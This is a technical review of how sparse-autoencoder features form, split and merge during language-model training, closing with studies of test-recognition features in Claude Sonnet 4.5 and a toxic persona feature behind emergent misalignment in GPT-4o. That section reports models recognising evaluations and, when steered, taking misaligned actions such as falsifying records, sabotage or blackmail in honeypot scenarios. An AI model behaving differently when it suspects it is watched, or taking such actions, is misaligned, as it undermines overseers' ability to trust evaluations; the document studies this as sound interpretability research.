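Dictionaries find features even in an untrained model, partly because the model assigns each token a random vector, and much of that vector remains in the later layers' activations. All occurrences of "century" therefore have similar activations from the start, and a dictionary can find a feature for them. Ge and colleagues found that most features in the first two layers of Pythia-160M existed at initialisation.

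Some of the long-lived features in Stecher and colleagues' study also have precursors at step 0. In Pythia-410M, 31% of them were already weakly active, firing on 0.1% to 1% of tokens. For Pythia-160M, the reported share varies within the paper from 35% to about 40%. Stecher and colleagues conclude that early training partly amplifies structure already present in the random weights. To support this, they would need the same share for features that didn't last, because if a third of those were also active at step 0, early activity wouldn't predict which features last.

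### Gradual and abrupt formation

Xu and colleagues designed a progress measure to test whether features form suddenly. For each feature, they take the tokens that activate it most at the final checkpoint, typically 25 tokens, each in its original context. They then run earlier checkpoints on the same text and measure how similar the activations on these tokens are to one another. The progress of feature *i* at step *t* is

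*Mᵢ*(*t*) = *S*(*Aᵢ*(*t*)) − *S*(*R*(*t*))

Here *Aᵢ*(*t*) is the set of activations on the chosen tokens, and *R*(*t*) is the set of activations on random tokens. *S* is the average similarity over all pairs in a set of *n* activations:

*S*(*A*) = [2 / (*n*(*n* − 1))] Σ cos(*xⱼ*, *xₖ*)

With 25 tokens, the sum covers 300 pairs. If their average cosine is 0.7 and the average for random tokens is 0.2, the progress is 0.5. Subtracting the random average prevents a false rise in progress when all of a model's activations turn toward the same direction, since both averages then increase together.

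In Pythia-410M, the curves for most features were smooth. Features for single tokens usually scored high from the start, as expected if they rely on the model's random token lists. Features for broader concepts started low, rose gradually and levelled off. Xu and colleagues conclude that features mostly form gradually.

However, an average over many tokens can look gradual even when each token changes suddenly. Suppose each of the 25 tokens acquires the concept abruptly, but at a different time, and two activations are similar only once both have it. When 12 tokens have acquired it, 66 of the 300 pairs are similar, so the measure is at 22% of its final value. It passes half only at the 18th token. The resulting curve is smooth and lags behind the typical token. A concept that strengthens slowly on all 25 tokens at once could produce the same curve, so telling the two cases apart would require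 a separate curve for each token.

The measure also takes its tokens from the final checkpoint, so it tracks only features that exist at the end of training. A concept that formed and later vanished would have no curve.

Ge and colleagues measured the time from a feature's first rise in norm to its peak, and found that some features form gradually and others abruptly. Their checkpoints are at most 1,000 steps apart before step 10,000, but about 14,000 steps (29 billion tokens) apart from step 47,000 on, so a late feature that took 10,000 steps to form could seem to appear all at once. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they measure different quantities, but a developer couldn't use either to predict how long a particular concept would take to go from its first trace to its full strength.

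### From words to wider concepts

In several studies, simple features tended to come before complex ones. Ge and colleagues had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 random features, from 1 for a single word to 5 for a theme that unites diverse contexts. Features with higher ratings tended to peak later, but the correlation was a modest 0.309, which means complexity accounts for less than 10% of the variation in peak times. A feature can also peak long after its birth.

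The order is clearer for specific types of features. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token formed mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which detect that a sequence is repeating and help predict its next token, formed mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. So did features that respond to a whole context, such as a computing topic.

In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) found a similar progression in a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained mainly on English and Japanese. They trained a separate SAE at each of six checkpoints (steps 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 988,240). At the earliest checkpoints, most features were active on unrelated fragments in both languages. Features for particular words in one language became common by the middle of training, and features for meanings shared between the languages became more common later.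 One feature in the final model was active on passages that define a term in either language.

The share of features active in both languages was therefore high at the start, fell, and rose again. The early mixed features had no clear meaning, so the later rise was not a return to the model's early state, though counting languages alone would have suggested it was. Inaba and colleagues labelled 100 features per checkpoint by hand to judge their meaning, which gives a margin of error of about 10 percentage points for a share near 50%. They compared the shares of each type without matching features between checkpoints, so their results show when each kind of feature appeared but not when individual features did.

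Inaba and colleagues found that word features became common only after the earliest checkpoints, while Xu and colleagues found them from the start, probably because the two studies define birth differently. Xu and colleagues use the finished model to pick out occurrences of a word, and these will resemble one another even in an untrained model. Inaba and colleagues apply a stricter test by asking whether an early checkpoint's features make sense on their own. They also studied the 12th of 24 layers, while the main results of Xu and colleagues come from layer 4 of a 24-layer model, where the activations probably retain more of the original token.

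Bayazit and colleagues date features by their effect on grammar and reach a compatible result. Pythia-1B's accuracy at subject–verb agreement rose from about 50% at 128 million tokens (roughly step 64) to over 90% at 4 billion (roughly step 2,000). At 1 billion tokens, the features that helped most included detectors for the word part "-ans" and the noun "woman". By 4 billion, the model also relied on broader features, such as one for plural nouns that refer to people.

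New features continued to matter after accuracy had levelled off. One feature, for nouns made from verbs, such as "performance", had 82% of its total effect at the last of three checkpoints. A flat accuracy curve is therefore poor evidence that new features have stopped forming. But it is very uncertain when this feature formed, because nearly 99% of training falls between the last two checkpoints, at 4 billion and 286 billion tokens.

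In BLOOM, the multilingual model in the same study, many early features were specific to one language, while later ones were more often shared by several. The ten most important agreement features for each language overlapped more at 341 billion tokens than at 55 billion, although accuracy was similar at both points. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages. The bilingual result showed the same order, with language-specific features appearing before shared ones, in a different model and under a different definition of birth, so the order is unlikely to be an artefact of either method.

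### Much later dates in Pythia-12B

Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, report much later births. They ran 25 checkpoints of Pythia-12B on about 26,000 exam questions from academic subjects. Fewer than 3% of the concepts they tracked were active in the first 1,000 steps. The share of active concepts rose by 19 percentage points at step 5,000 and by another 17.5 between steps 10,000 and 20,000. It then fell by 32 points and rose by 56 between steps 30,000 and 40,000. Physics, mathematics and law showed some activity from the first steps, while history, biology and chemistry showed none until about step 10,000.

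These dates may reflect the dictionary more than the model. Sawmya and colleagues trained one SAE on the last checkpoint and applied it to all the earlier ones. Ge and colleagues found that feature directions turn sharply near step 1,000 and keep rotating afterwards, so this SAE can miss concepts already present in earlier checkpoints. The sudden fall and recovery between steps 20,000 and 40,000 would be less surprising if the model's activations had moved out of alignment with the fixed dictionary and back than if the model had lost and relearned a third of its concepts. Sawmya and colleagues suggest a reorganisation of the features as one explanation.

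The SAE was also very coarse, with 512 features and only one active per question, so a concept could be readable from the activation and still never be the strongest feature on any question.

The comparison of model sizes has a similar problem. In models with up to 160 million parameters, fewer than 5% of the concepts were active, compared with about 95% in the 410-million-parameter model. Sawmya and colleagues interpret this as a capacity threshold. To use the 12-billion-parameter model's dictionary on smaller models, they first rotated each model's activations to match the large model's. One of their two checks on this rotation, which compares similarities between individual questions, also improved sharply at 410 million parameters. So the concepts may have become visible because the rotation started to work. Other researchers have found thousands of readable features in Pythia-160M, although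 not necessarily for the same academic subjects.

The table sets the dates beside the methods behind them.

| Study | Checkpoints | Event dated | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | 32, of which 20 before step 10,000 | Rise in decoder norm | Most features begin near step 1,000 |
| Xu and colleagues | About 60 in the main example | Growing similarity of the final top tokens | Word features from the start, concepts gradually |
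| Stecher and colleagues | 7, none between steps 0 and 1,000 | No match at the previous checkpoint | Most births by step 1,000 |
| Inaba and colleagues | 6, mostly ten times further apart each time | Recognisable meaning | Words by mid-training, shared concepts later |
| Bayazit and colleagues | 2 or 3 per crosscoder | Effect on grammar | Word detectors first, grammatical classes later |
| Sawmya and colleagues | 25, mostly 10,000 steps apart after step 10,000 | Activity in the final model's dictionary | Large jumps up to step 40,000 |

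### Predicting which features will last

If early features shaped the rest of training, a developer might be able to identify the important ones early. Stecher and colleagues tested this by fitting a simple classifier to the 3,198 features active in Pythia-160M at step 1,000. Of these, 37 later met the study's criterion for persistence. The most informative of the six properties the classifier used described how broadly a feature was active and how many narrower features were nested under it.

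The classifier's AUC was 0.80, and a similar classifier for Pythia-410M reached 0.83. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive case (here, a future long-lived feature) above a randomly chosen negative one, so chance is 0.5.

An AUC of 0.80 is of limited use here because long-lived features are so rare. The average long-lived feature ranks above 80% of the 3,161 others, but about 630 still rank above it. When Stecher and colleagues took the 37 highest-ranked features, only four were long-lived. That is about nine times as many as expected by chance, but it misses 33 of the 37 long-lived features. Taking the top 370 would find about 17 of them, along with some 350 false alarms.

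They also report an AUC of 0.76 for layer 11 with the classifier trained on the other layers. But by their own counts, none of the 37 features is in layer 11, and an AUC can't be calculated without positive cases, so the figure is not evidence that the classifier works on new layers.

Even the valid scores may partly measure how easy a feature is to track. A broad feature is less likely to fall below the minimum activity at a later checkpoint, and SAEs recover frequent features more reliably. One could test this by training a second dictionary at every checkpoint and checking whether the classifier still works for features that both dictionaries contain. The classifier also can't assess features that don't exist yet, and in this model those included 14 of the 51 long-lived features.

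### What early births imply for abstract concepts

The early wave consists largely of broad or simple features. It is weak evidence about when a model forms a rare concept, such as the concept of being tested, because rare concepts have had little chance to form by step 1,000. If one token in a million came from text about tests of AI systems, Pythia would have seen about 2,100 such tokens by then, compared with about 300,000 by the end of training. The trackers could also miss a rare concept that did form early.

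Early features could still matter as components of later ones. To detect a repeated sequence, a model needs information about which token came before which, and previous-token features do form before most induction features. A missing component might therefore show that a concept can't have formed yet, but finding the component is much weaker evidence that the concept has formed, since many induction features formed tens of thousands of steps after the previous-token features.

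None of these studies followed features into post-training, the stages after pretraining. Ge and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to those stages. Stecher and colleagues predict that fine-tuning will rotate the directions of long-lived features without changing the text they respond to, but they have not tested this.

Post-training could also give an old feature a new role. During pretraining, a model might form a feature for descriptions of tests from ordinary text about exams and software, but start using it to choose answers only after developers rewarded the model for its behaviour in evaluations. Judged by detection, strength or meaning, the feature would have been born in pretraining, but its effect on the model's behaviour would have begun in post-training.

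## Splitting and merging

A feature recorded as a birth may have split off from an older one, and a feature recorded as a death may have merged into another. Such events are hard to establish, partly because interpretability researchers already use "feature splitting" for something else. They usually mean that a wide dictionary has several features where a narrow one has a single feature, though both describe the same checkpoint. Unlike this dictionary split, a model split is an event in training, in which the model starts to distinguish things it used to treat alike.

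### Wider dictionaries divide features

Bricken and colleagues described dictionary splits in 2023, using dictionaries with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 features trained on the same layer of a small model. The smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, a code that writes data as letters and digits. The middle one had three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. The largest had many more. The model was the same each time, so these splits were not changes in the model.

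One conjecture is that the model has many fine-grained features, which a small dictionary can only summarise. If so, a wider dictionary reveals distinctions already present in the model. Another possibility is that the narrow features are combinations of a few basic ones, and that training the dictionary produces them because one combined feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than several separate ones.

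*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* reported the same effect in 2024 for dictionaries trained on embeddings of astronomy and computer science abstracts. The researchers compared dictionaries with 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 features, and matched each feature in a larger dictionary to the one with the most similar direction in a smaller dictionary. Some features recurred almost unchanged, and others covered part of their match's subject. A few had little in common with their match in meaning or in the abstracts that activated them, so having a match in a smaller dictionary is not evidence of a split. Matches also became less similar when the researchers kept the dictionary's size fixed and let more features be active at once. A comparison between checkpoints therefore has to hold constant both the dictionary's size and the number of features that can be active at once.

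*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning inevitably splits hierarchies, so a split is little evidence of whether the model has a general concept. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for concepts that occupy several dimensions. An accurate dictionary has to split such a concept if it has more dimensions than the number of features that can be active at once.

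For example, suppose a concept's activations can point in any direction within a plane, and the dictionary can use only one feature at a time for them. To keep the squared error below 10% of an activation's squared length, every activation must lie within about 18 degrees of some feature, which takes ten features. Keeping the error below 1% takes 32. If two features could be active together, three features could reproduce every activation exactly. A later dictionary could therefore contain more features for an unchanged concept only because it fits its checkpoint more accurately.

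### Absorption

In a dictionary, a more specific feature can also fire in place of a general one on some inputs. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this absorption in *A is for Absorption*. They studied features for the first letter of a word, where the right answer is always known. In one dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, feature 6510 seemed to detect words that start with S. It was active on most such words but not on "short", where feature 1085 was active instead.

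Training favours this because it lowers the penalty without making the reconstruction worse. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" by the direction (1, 0) and the word "short" by (0, 1), so that its activation on "short" is (1, 1). A dictionary with one feature for each direction needs both at strength 1, a total of 2. If the feature for "short" has the direction (0.71, 0.71) instead, it can reproduce the activation alone at strength 1.41. The "starts with S" feature is then inactive on "short", even though the word starts with S.

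The real features fit this account. The direction of feature 1085 had a cosine of only 0.12 with a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the figure for feature 6510. But feature 1085 was about five times as strong on "short", so it contributed about as much of the S direction. Setting it to zero greatly weakened the model's preference for S as the first letter. When the researchers first removed the S component from the feature's direction, setting the feature to zero had no significant effect. The model therefore still represented the fact that "short" starts with S, but not through the feature that seemed to stand for "starts with S".

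Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity did not remove it. It is less clear how common absorption is. The 2026 survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that the measured rates depend on three hand-set thresholds and come without an estimate of false positives.

Absorption could easily be mistaken for a split in the model. In an artificial test, Chanin and colleagues gave a dictionary a general feature active on 25% of inputs and a specific one active on 5%. When the two were independent, the dictionary recovered both. When the specific feature could occur only together with the general one, the dictionary's general feature stopped firing on inputs that contained both, a fifth of the inputs it had 
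covered. If absorption happened at a later checkpoint but not at an earlier one, a tracker would record an 80/20 split even though the model had not changed.

Some divisions leave no such gap. In another Gemma dictionary, one feature was active on words starting with a capital L and another on words starting with a lowercase l. Together they covered the general concept, and Chanin and colleagues consider this kind of division largely harmless. They detect it by training a probe on the best single feature and then on the best two. Adding the second feature greatly improved the probe for L but not for N.

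### Dictionaries trained on known features

A real model's true features are unknown, but a researcher can build artificial data from a known list of features. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, built such data from 256 features in a 64-dimensional space. Some features came in nested pairs, in which the specific feature could be active only when the general one was. For a single nested pair, a theoretical result predicts that the best dictionary merges the features, as in absorption, with one direction for the general feature and another for the sum of the two.

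The study defined three outcomes in advance:

- Recovery: every true feature has its own direction in the dictionary, with a cosine of at least 0.95.
- Merge: a direction is almost exactly a weighted sum of two true features, and its cosine with each is at most 0.9.
- Split: two or more active directions each have a cosine of at least 0.95 with the same true feature.

None of the 200 dictionaries recovered all the features. Only 215 of 51,200 possible matches (0.42%) succeeded. No dictionary contained a merge, even when every feature belonged to a nested pair. Splits appeared in five of the 20 dictionaries with 512 features and in none of the 180 with 256. Plascencia then trained another 3,300 dictionaries with a faster, more common method, across more settings. None of these recovered all the features or contained a merge, and splits again appeared only in dictionaries with 512 features.

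Yet the dictionaries reconstructed the data almost perfectly. Those with 256 features did so by using 12 to 28 times as many features at once as were really active. In one setting, doubling the training changed almost nothing. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the right features, and a tracker could be following directions that don't correspond to any real feature.

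The lack of merges in Plascencia's test doesn't show that trained dictionaries never merge features. The test used one random set of true features and a plain SAE design without the refinements that many newer ones have. The nested features were also much rarer than the others, so the effects of nesting and rarity can't be separated. Chanin and colleagues did find absorption in a smaller test with four features. How often a dictionary merges or absorbs features evidently depends on the data and the design, so a rate measured in one setting can't be used to correct the counts in another.

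The splits also differ from those in base64 because the true features had no narrower parts, so each split was a duplicate. A dictionary with room for an extra feature can learn two features for one concept, even when the concept can't be divided further.

### Evidence from training

Three studies of training report changes that resemble splits or merges in the model, but none of them establishes one.

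Xu and colleagues sorted 256 features of Pythia-410M by how the meaning of each index changed. In the "maintaining" pattern, a feature for a particular word stays the same. In "shifting", an index moves from one meaning to another. In "grouping", an index that was at first active on unrelated text becomes active on text with a common meaning. Grouping is better described as formation than as a merge, because a merge requires at least two earlier features and here there was only noise. Shifting is not a split either, since there is one index before and one after, and the dictionary could equally have reused that index.

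Their feature for the word "firm" comes closer to a split. It stopped responding to passages about firm mattresses and firm threats, and ended up responding only to companies. Showing a split would also require finding another feature that started responding to those passages, but the example follows only one feature index.

They also describe something close to a merge. Early in training, passages containing different forms of a word, such as "utilize" and "utilizing", often produce separate clusters of activations, which gradually move together during training. The activations themselves change, so this can't be an effect of how the dictionary divides them. The change fits a merge well, but it doesn't show that each form once had its own feature, or that the model stopped distinguishing the forms. A wide dictionary trained on the final checkpoint might still have a feature for each form.

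Stecher and colleagues found that narrow features increasingly nest under broad, long-lived ones. In Pythia-160M, the share of active features nested this way rose from 31% at step 1,000 to 64% at the end of training. They call this differentiation, which suggests that broad features divide. In their list of events, however, the term means that a single feature ends up with nothing nested under it.

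About half of the rise in the share of active features that are nested came from a fall in the number of active features. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the share rose from 45% to 62%, while the number of nested features barely changed, from 1,396 to 1,415. The number of active features fell from 3,115 to 2,295, mostly because the dictionary for layer 11 failed, and this fall accounts for nearly all of the increase in the share.

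The links provide little evidence that one feature came from another. Each link connects two features at the same checkpoint, and the paper's definition requires the broad feature to be in an earlier layer than the narrow one. A narrow feature could nest under a broad feature because it split off from that feature, or because it represents a new concept that happens to occur in the same contexts. Linked features also shared few of their eight strongest tokens, fewer than 0.5 on average.

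The paper also uses its containment index in two incompatible ways. It defines the index as a share, which can't exceed 1, but then calls a feature a root if its index is at least 10 and gives the feature for sentence openers an index of 243. These figures make sense only as counts of the features nested under a feature. The formula for chance overlap, as printed, wrongly divides by how often the narrow feature is active, so unrelated pairs would pass whenever that feature is active less than half the time. A separate threshold is meant to keep the expected number of chance links to ten or fewer per checkpoint. Nesting is equally consistent with a history of splits and a history of births.

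Ge and colleagues studied which features help Pythia-160M with sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where the verb has to agree with "teachers" and not with "desk". They compared each sentence with a version in which the subject had the other number, and estimated each feature's contribution as

contribution = (strength in the original − strength in the altered version) × gradient

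The gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for the right verb changes with the feature's strength. If a feature has strength 4 in the original sentence and 1 in the altered one, and the gradient is 0.2, its estimated contribution is (4 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.6. To make the estimate more accurate, the researchers averaged the gradient over points between the two versions.

Features for plural nouns formed first. Three other features then each made the largest contribution in turn. One marks compound subjects and phrases that follow a noun, such as "near the desk". The other two mark the end of such a phrase, one more accurately than the other. This is good evidence that the model changed which features it relied on, but a feature can gain or lose influence without forming, splitting or merging. The two features for the ends of phrases might be an older and a refined version of one concept,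 or two concepts that were always separate.

A more promising pair is a feature for plural nouns and a narrower one for plural subjects, which look like a parent and a child. The parent persisted, so at most a new concept formed inside it. A common origin would be more likely if their decoder directions in the crosscoder were nearly the same early on and later moved apart.

### A test for a model split

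Evidence for a model split has to rule out dictionary splits, absorption and refit variation. A researcher who suspects that one feature became two could proceed as follows:

1. Use dictionaries of equal width at both checkpoints, with the same limit on active features and the same training text. Also train a much wider dictionary on the old checkpoint, and check that it doesn't already contain the two children.
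2. Check that each child's firing set lies mostly inside the old parent's, that the children together cover most of the parent, and that they overlap little.
3. Repeat the comparison with several random seeds at each checkpoint.
4. Ablate each child, meaning set its strength to zero, and also steer the model with it, meaning add its direction to the activations. The two children should have different effects. Removing the parent at the old checkpoint should have had similar effects on both kinds of text.

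The wider dictionary is necessary because two dictionaries of the same width can still differ in how finely they divide concepts. If the model loses some concepts between the checkpoints, the later dictionary has spare features, which may divide a concept that hasn't changed. A wider dictionary for the earlier checkpoint would probably show the same division.

By Plascencia's account, *Tree SAE* (2026) argues that a child feature can be active only where its parent is and still not be a more specific kind of the same thing, so it adds a condition on reconstruction. Containment also has to be measured against the parent at the old checkpoint, because absorption may have stopped the general feature in the new dictionary from firing on the tokens that the child now covers.

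The effects matter most, but they are easy to misread. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) shows that when several features together represent one concept, each feature tested alone has only a scaled-down version of the concept's effect. A weak effect is no evidence against a split, and two weak effects of the same kind suggest that the dictionary has merely divided one concept. Comparing the pattern of effects works better than comparing their size. One way is to list how each ablation changes the probabilities of many next words and calculate the cosine between the lists.

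Only a comparison with the old checkpoint can show that a difference between features' effects is new. The base64 features of Bricken and colleagues would pass a test that looked only for different effects at the new checkpoint. The one for digits made another digit less likely to follow, because the model's tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token. But the model was already treating digits and letters differently, and the narrow dictionary had not shown it.

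### The mirror test for a merge

In a merge, two old features become one new one. The new feature should fire on most of the text that each old feature fired on and on little else, and this result should repeat across seeds. The old features should have had different effects, but removing the new feature should have the same effect on both kinds of text.

To test whether two features have merged, researchers can train a wider dictionary at the new checkpoint. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* explains that a dictionary with fewer features than the model can reduce its error by combining features that tend to occur together, which researchers call hedging. If the wider dictionary still contains the two old features, the model has not merged them.

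A general feature may also form while both specific ones survive, which counts as a birth even if the new feature covers everything they do.

### An invented example

Suppose a model has a feature for "being examined" at step 20,000. It is active on 200 tokens of the reference sample, 150 from passages about school exams and 50 from passages about evaluations of AI systems. At step 60,000, the dictionary has two features instead:

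| Feature at step 60,000 | Active tokens | Of these, in the old firing set | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| School exam | 140 | 135 | 96% |
| AI evaluation | 48 | 45 | 94% |

The two firing sets don't overlap, and together they cover 90% of the old one. If the features are either on or off, the exam feature's correlation with the old feature is about 0.81 and the evaluation feature's is about 0.46. A tracker with a match threshold of 0.5 would therefore record the exam feature as a continuation and the evaluation feature as an unrelated birth, while containment points to a split.

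The researcher trains five dictionaries on each checkpoint. All five from the earlier checkpoint contain the general feature but not the pair, while four of the five from the later checkpoint contain the pair. If the pair had the same chance of appearing in every dictionary, a result this clear would have a probability below 1%, whatever that chance was. But a search through 1,000 candidate pairs might still produce several such results by luck. A dictionary four times as wide, trained on step 20,000, doesn't contain the pair either.

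Measuring effects requires carefully matched text. Passages about school exams and AI evaluations usually contain different words, and even an untrained model has different activations for different words. The passages should therefore be identical except for an early clue about who is being examined, and the measurements should come from later words that both versions contain. The table shows how removing each feature changes the log-probability of three possible next words.

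| Feature removed | Passages | "score" | "pupil" | "benchmark" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being examined, step 20,000 | School exams | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Being examined, step 20,000 | AI evaluations | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| School exam, step 60,000 | School exams | −0.3 | −0.5 | 0 |
| AI evaluation, step 60,000 | AI evaluations | −0.3 | 0 | −0.5 |

At step 20,000, the effects on the two kinds of passage are identical, with a cosine of 1, but at step 60,000 the cosine is only 0.26. The steering result is consistent with this, since adding the direction for AI evaluation to neutral text makes "benchmark" more likely but not "pupil". The candidate passes all four parts of the test, so the researcher can report that between these steps the model came to distinguish AI evaluations from school exams.

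Both new features still affect "score", so the model may have kept its general concept of being examined, and the dictionary may have absorbed that concept into both features. To test this, the researcher can repeat Chanin and colleagues' experiment by training a probe for the general concept, removing its direction from both features and ablating them again. If only the effect on "score" disappears, the model kept the general concept and formed two specific ones within it. The lineage should then show the general concept as continuing, but the date of the new distinction stays the same.

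Suppose that by step 100,000 the dictionary again has a single feature for being examined. It is active on 190 tokens, including 130 of the exam feature's 140 and 45 of the evaluation feature's 48. Removing it lowers the probability of "score" by the same amount in both kinds of passage and doesn't change the probability of "pupil" or "benchmark". If other seeds give the same result and a wider dictionary at step 100,000 has no separate exam and evaluation features, the two concepts have merged. If the wider dictionary has both features, and they still have separate effects on "pupil" and "benchmark", the model still distinguishes AI evaluations from school exams, and the tracker should record both features as continuing.

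## Situational awareness and deception features across training stages

Developers who worry about deception, or about models that recognise tests, have looked mainly at post-training. Several studies follow a worrying representation from one post-training stage to another, and most find that a feature became more active. Such growth leaves open whether the concept formed in post-training or long before.

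### Signs of suspicion in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes what Anthropic believed to be the first audit of a frontier model's internals before release. The researchers trained one SAE on the middle layer of a post-training checkpoint and checked that its reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other checkpoints. They then used it to compare an early post-training checkpoint with the final model. For each of several sets of text, they averaged each feature's strength over all tokens and ranked the features by how much the average had risen.

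Four of these sets tempted the model to misbehave. The synthetic honeypots, for example, are invented scenarios in which an AI agent could benefit from deleting evidence or falsifying records. The researchers singled out four features that rose on such tests. The table gives their ranks among the features that rose most, with a dash for ranks outside the top ten. The last row is a feature the researchers did not single out.

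| Feature | Honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content | – | 7 | – | – |
| Colons in structured data | 6 | – | 4 | 4 |

The feature for colons outranked the one for machine-generated text on three of the four tests. A high rank alone is therefore weak evidence that a feature is worrying, and people still had to read the list to judge which ones were. The rise in suspicion was specific to the tests, however. Features barely changed on pretraining documents, and on ordinary chat questions the large changes were mostly in chat-format features.

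On three of the tests, the averages included the model's own answers. The final model more often remarked that it was being tested, and the features might have responded to that remark. On the honeypots, the measurements covered only the prompts, which rules out this explanation.

A comparison of outputs, which needs no dictionary, pointed the same way. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the researchers exaggerated the difference between two models' scores:

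amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

Amplifying the difference between two models means adding α times the change in each word's score to the new model's score. If the old model scores a word at 1 and the new one at 2, setting α to 1 gives 3. Amplifying the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, made the model identify honeypot scenarios as tests more often, and often sooner.

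### Suppressing the suspicion

To test whether the model used these features, the researchers steered it away from them by subtracting a feature's direction at every token. They did this with the four features and with six others on themes such as fantasy and living in a simulation. They also used four directions obtained by subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on another, such as a prompt introducing a real scenario from one introducing a fictional scenario.

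| Test | Called it a test, without steering | Misaligned actions, without steering | Misaligned actions, with steering | Misaligned actions, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not reported |

Steering away from ten random features at the same strength produced no misaligned actions on the honeypots. If each feature was tested on all 100 prompts, there were no misaligned actions in 1,000 responses, so a rate of 8% or 9% is very unlikely to be a side effect of disturbing the model. But most of the directions produced rates of only 0–5%, and a single misaligned response in 100 could easily be chance. The random features are also a less closely matched control for the four directions made from prompts, because the researchers did not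 scale those directions to the same length.

Steering had a larger effect on an earlier checkpoint. The model almost stopped mentioning tests, and on the honeypots its rate of misaligned actions sometimes exceeded that of Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model's behaviour later improved in ways that don't depend on recognising tests. Suppressing these directions changed the earlier checkpoint's behaviour, so the model was probably already using them by then.

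The features were much worse at explaining single responses. The researchers drew 1,000 responses to the honeypots from the earlier checkpoint, because the final model mentioned the test too often to leave enough cases for comparison. Among responses that did not mention a test, the features' strengths predicted misaligned actions only weakly, and even more weakly when the researchers measured the features on the prompt alone. A rise in the features' average strength can therefore show a trend across checkpoints but reveal little about any one conversation.

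Anthropic cautions that strategic deception isn't needed to explain these results, since recognising a test might just remind the model of its ethical principles. Consistent with this, when steering did cause misbehaviour, the model most often went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios rather than pursuing goals of its own. The search for changed features also found none related to deception or secrecy, though Anthropic calls these experiments far from airtight. One reason for doubt is that the feature dictionary stayed the same throughout.

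### Why growth in a fixed dictionary can't establish a birth

A fixed SAE can describe a model only in terms of the features it already has. Suppose that it has a feature for fictional content whose strength is simply the first number in the activation, and that this strength rises from 1 to 3 on a test scenario. At least three different histories would produce the same rise:

| What happened in the model | Early activation | Late activation | Strength of the feature |
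|---|---|---|---|
| The concept grew stronger | (1, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) | 1, then 3 |
| The concept's direction turned | (1, 2.8, 0) | (3, 0, 0) | 1, then 3 |
| A new concept formed beside it | (1, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 4) | 1, then 3 |

In the last row, the new concept adds (2, 0, 4) to the activation. The fixed dictionary assigns the 2 to the fiction feature and, if it has no feature for the third coordinate, leaves the 4 unexplained. The researcher therefore mistakes the new concept for growth in the fiction feature.

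The missing part raises the squared reconstruction error by 16 on each token where the concept appears. If that is one token in 1,000, the average error rises by only 0.016. Checking that the overall error stayed stable, as Anthropic did, would probably not reveal such a small increase. A concept of deception that formed after the checkpoint used to train the SAE could therefore be absent from every list of rising features.

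A strength of zero at the early checkpoint would also not prove that the concept was absent, because the model might have represented it in a direction that the SAE doesn't detect. This may have happened when Sawmya, Adler and Shavit applied a dictionary of the final Pythia-12B to its earlier checkpoints.

Telling these histories apart requires evidence from the early checkpoint. A researcher can train dictionaries on it with several seeds, train a linear probe on its activations, or steer it with the feature's direction. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the steering results support growth. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that when prompted, the model was not especially good compared with earlier models at saying whether something was an evaluation, which also supports growth. Anthropic suggests that the model may have been able to recognise tests near the start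 of post-training, and that this recognition then became more salient.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

There is better evidence that an important feature existed before fine-tuning in the case of emergent misalignment, where narrow fine-tuning makes a model behave badly in general. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using pretraining text. They applied it to the model before and after fine-tuning on insecure code or on wrong advice about topics such as health and car maintenance. From the 1,000 features whose activation rose most on 44 test questions, they picked the ten that most influenced misalignment when used for steering.

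The most influential feature, which the researchers call the toxic persona feature, is active on the words of morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made that model give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Since the direction already had this effect before fine-tuning, fine-tuning strengthened an existing feature. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to imitate such characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad answers made the toxic persona more active.

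The feature's rise separated all the misaligned models in the main comparison from the aligned ones. This is partly because the researchers selected it from a ranking of features by how much they rose in nine of the same misaligned models.

Another experiment comes closer to an early warning. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect examples. With 5% incorrect examples, the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment appeared at 25% incorrect examples for health advice and 75% for code. The feature therefore responds to a smaller share of incorrect examples than the behavioural test does. But the researchers trained a separate model on each mixture and examined it only after fine-tuning. Testing whether the feature also rises earlier than misalignment within a single run would require checkpoints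 from that run.

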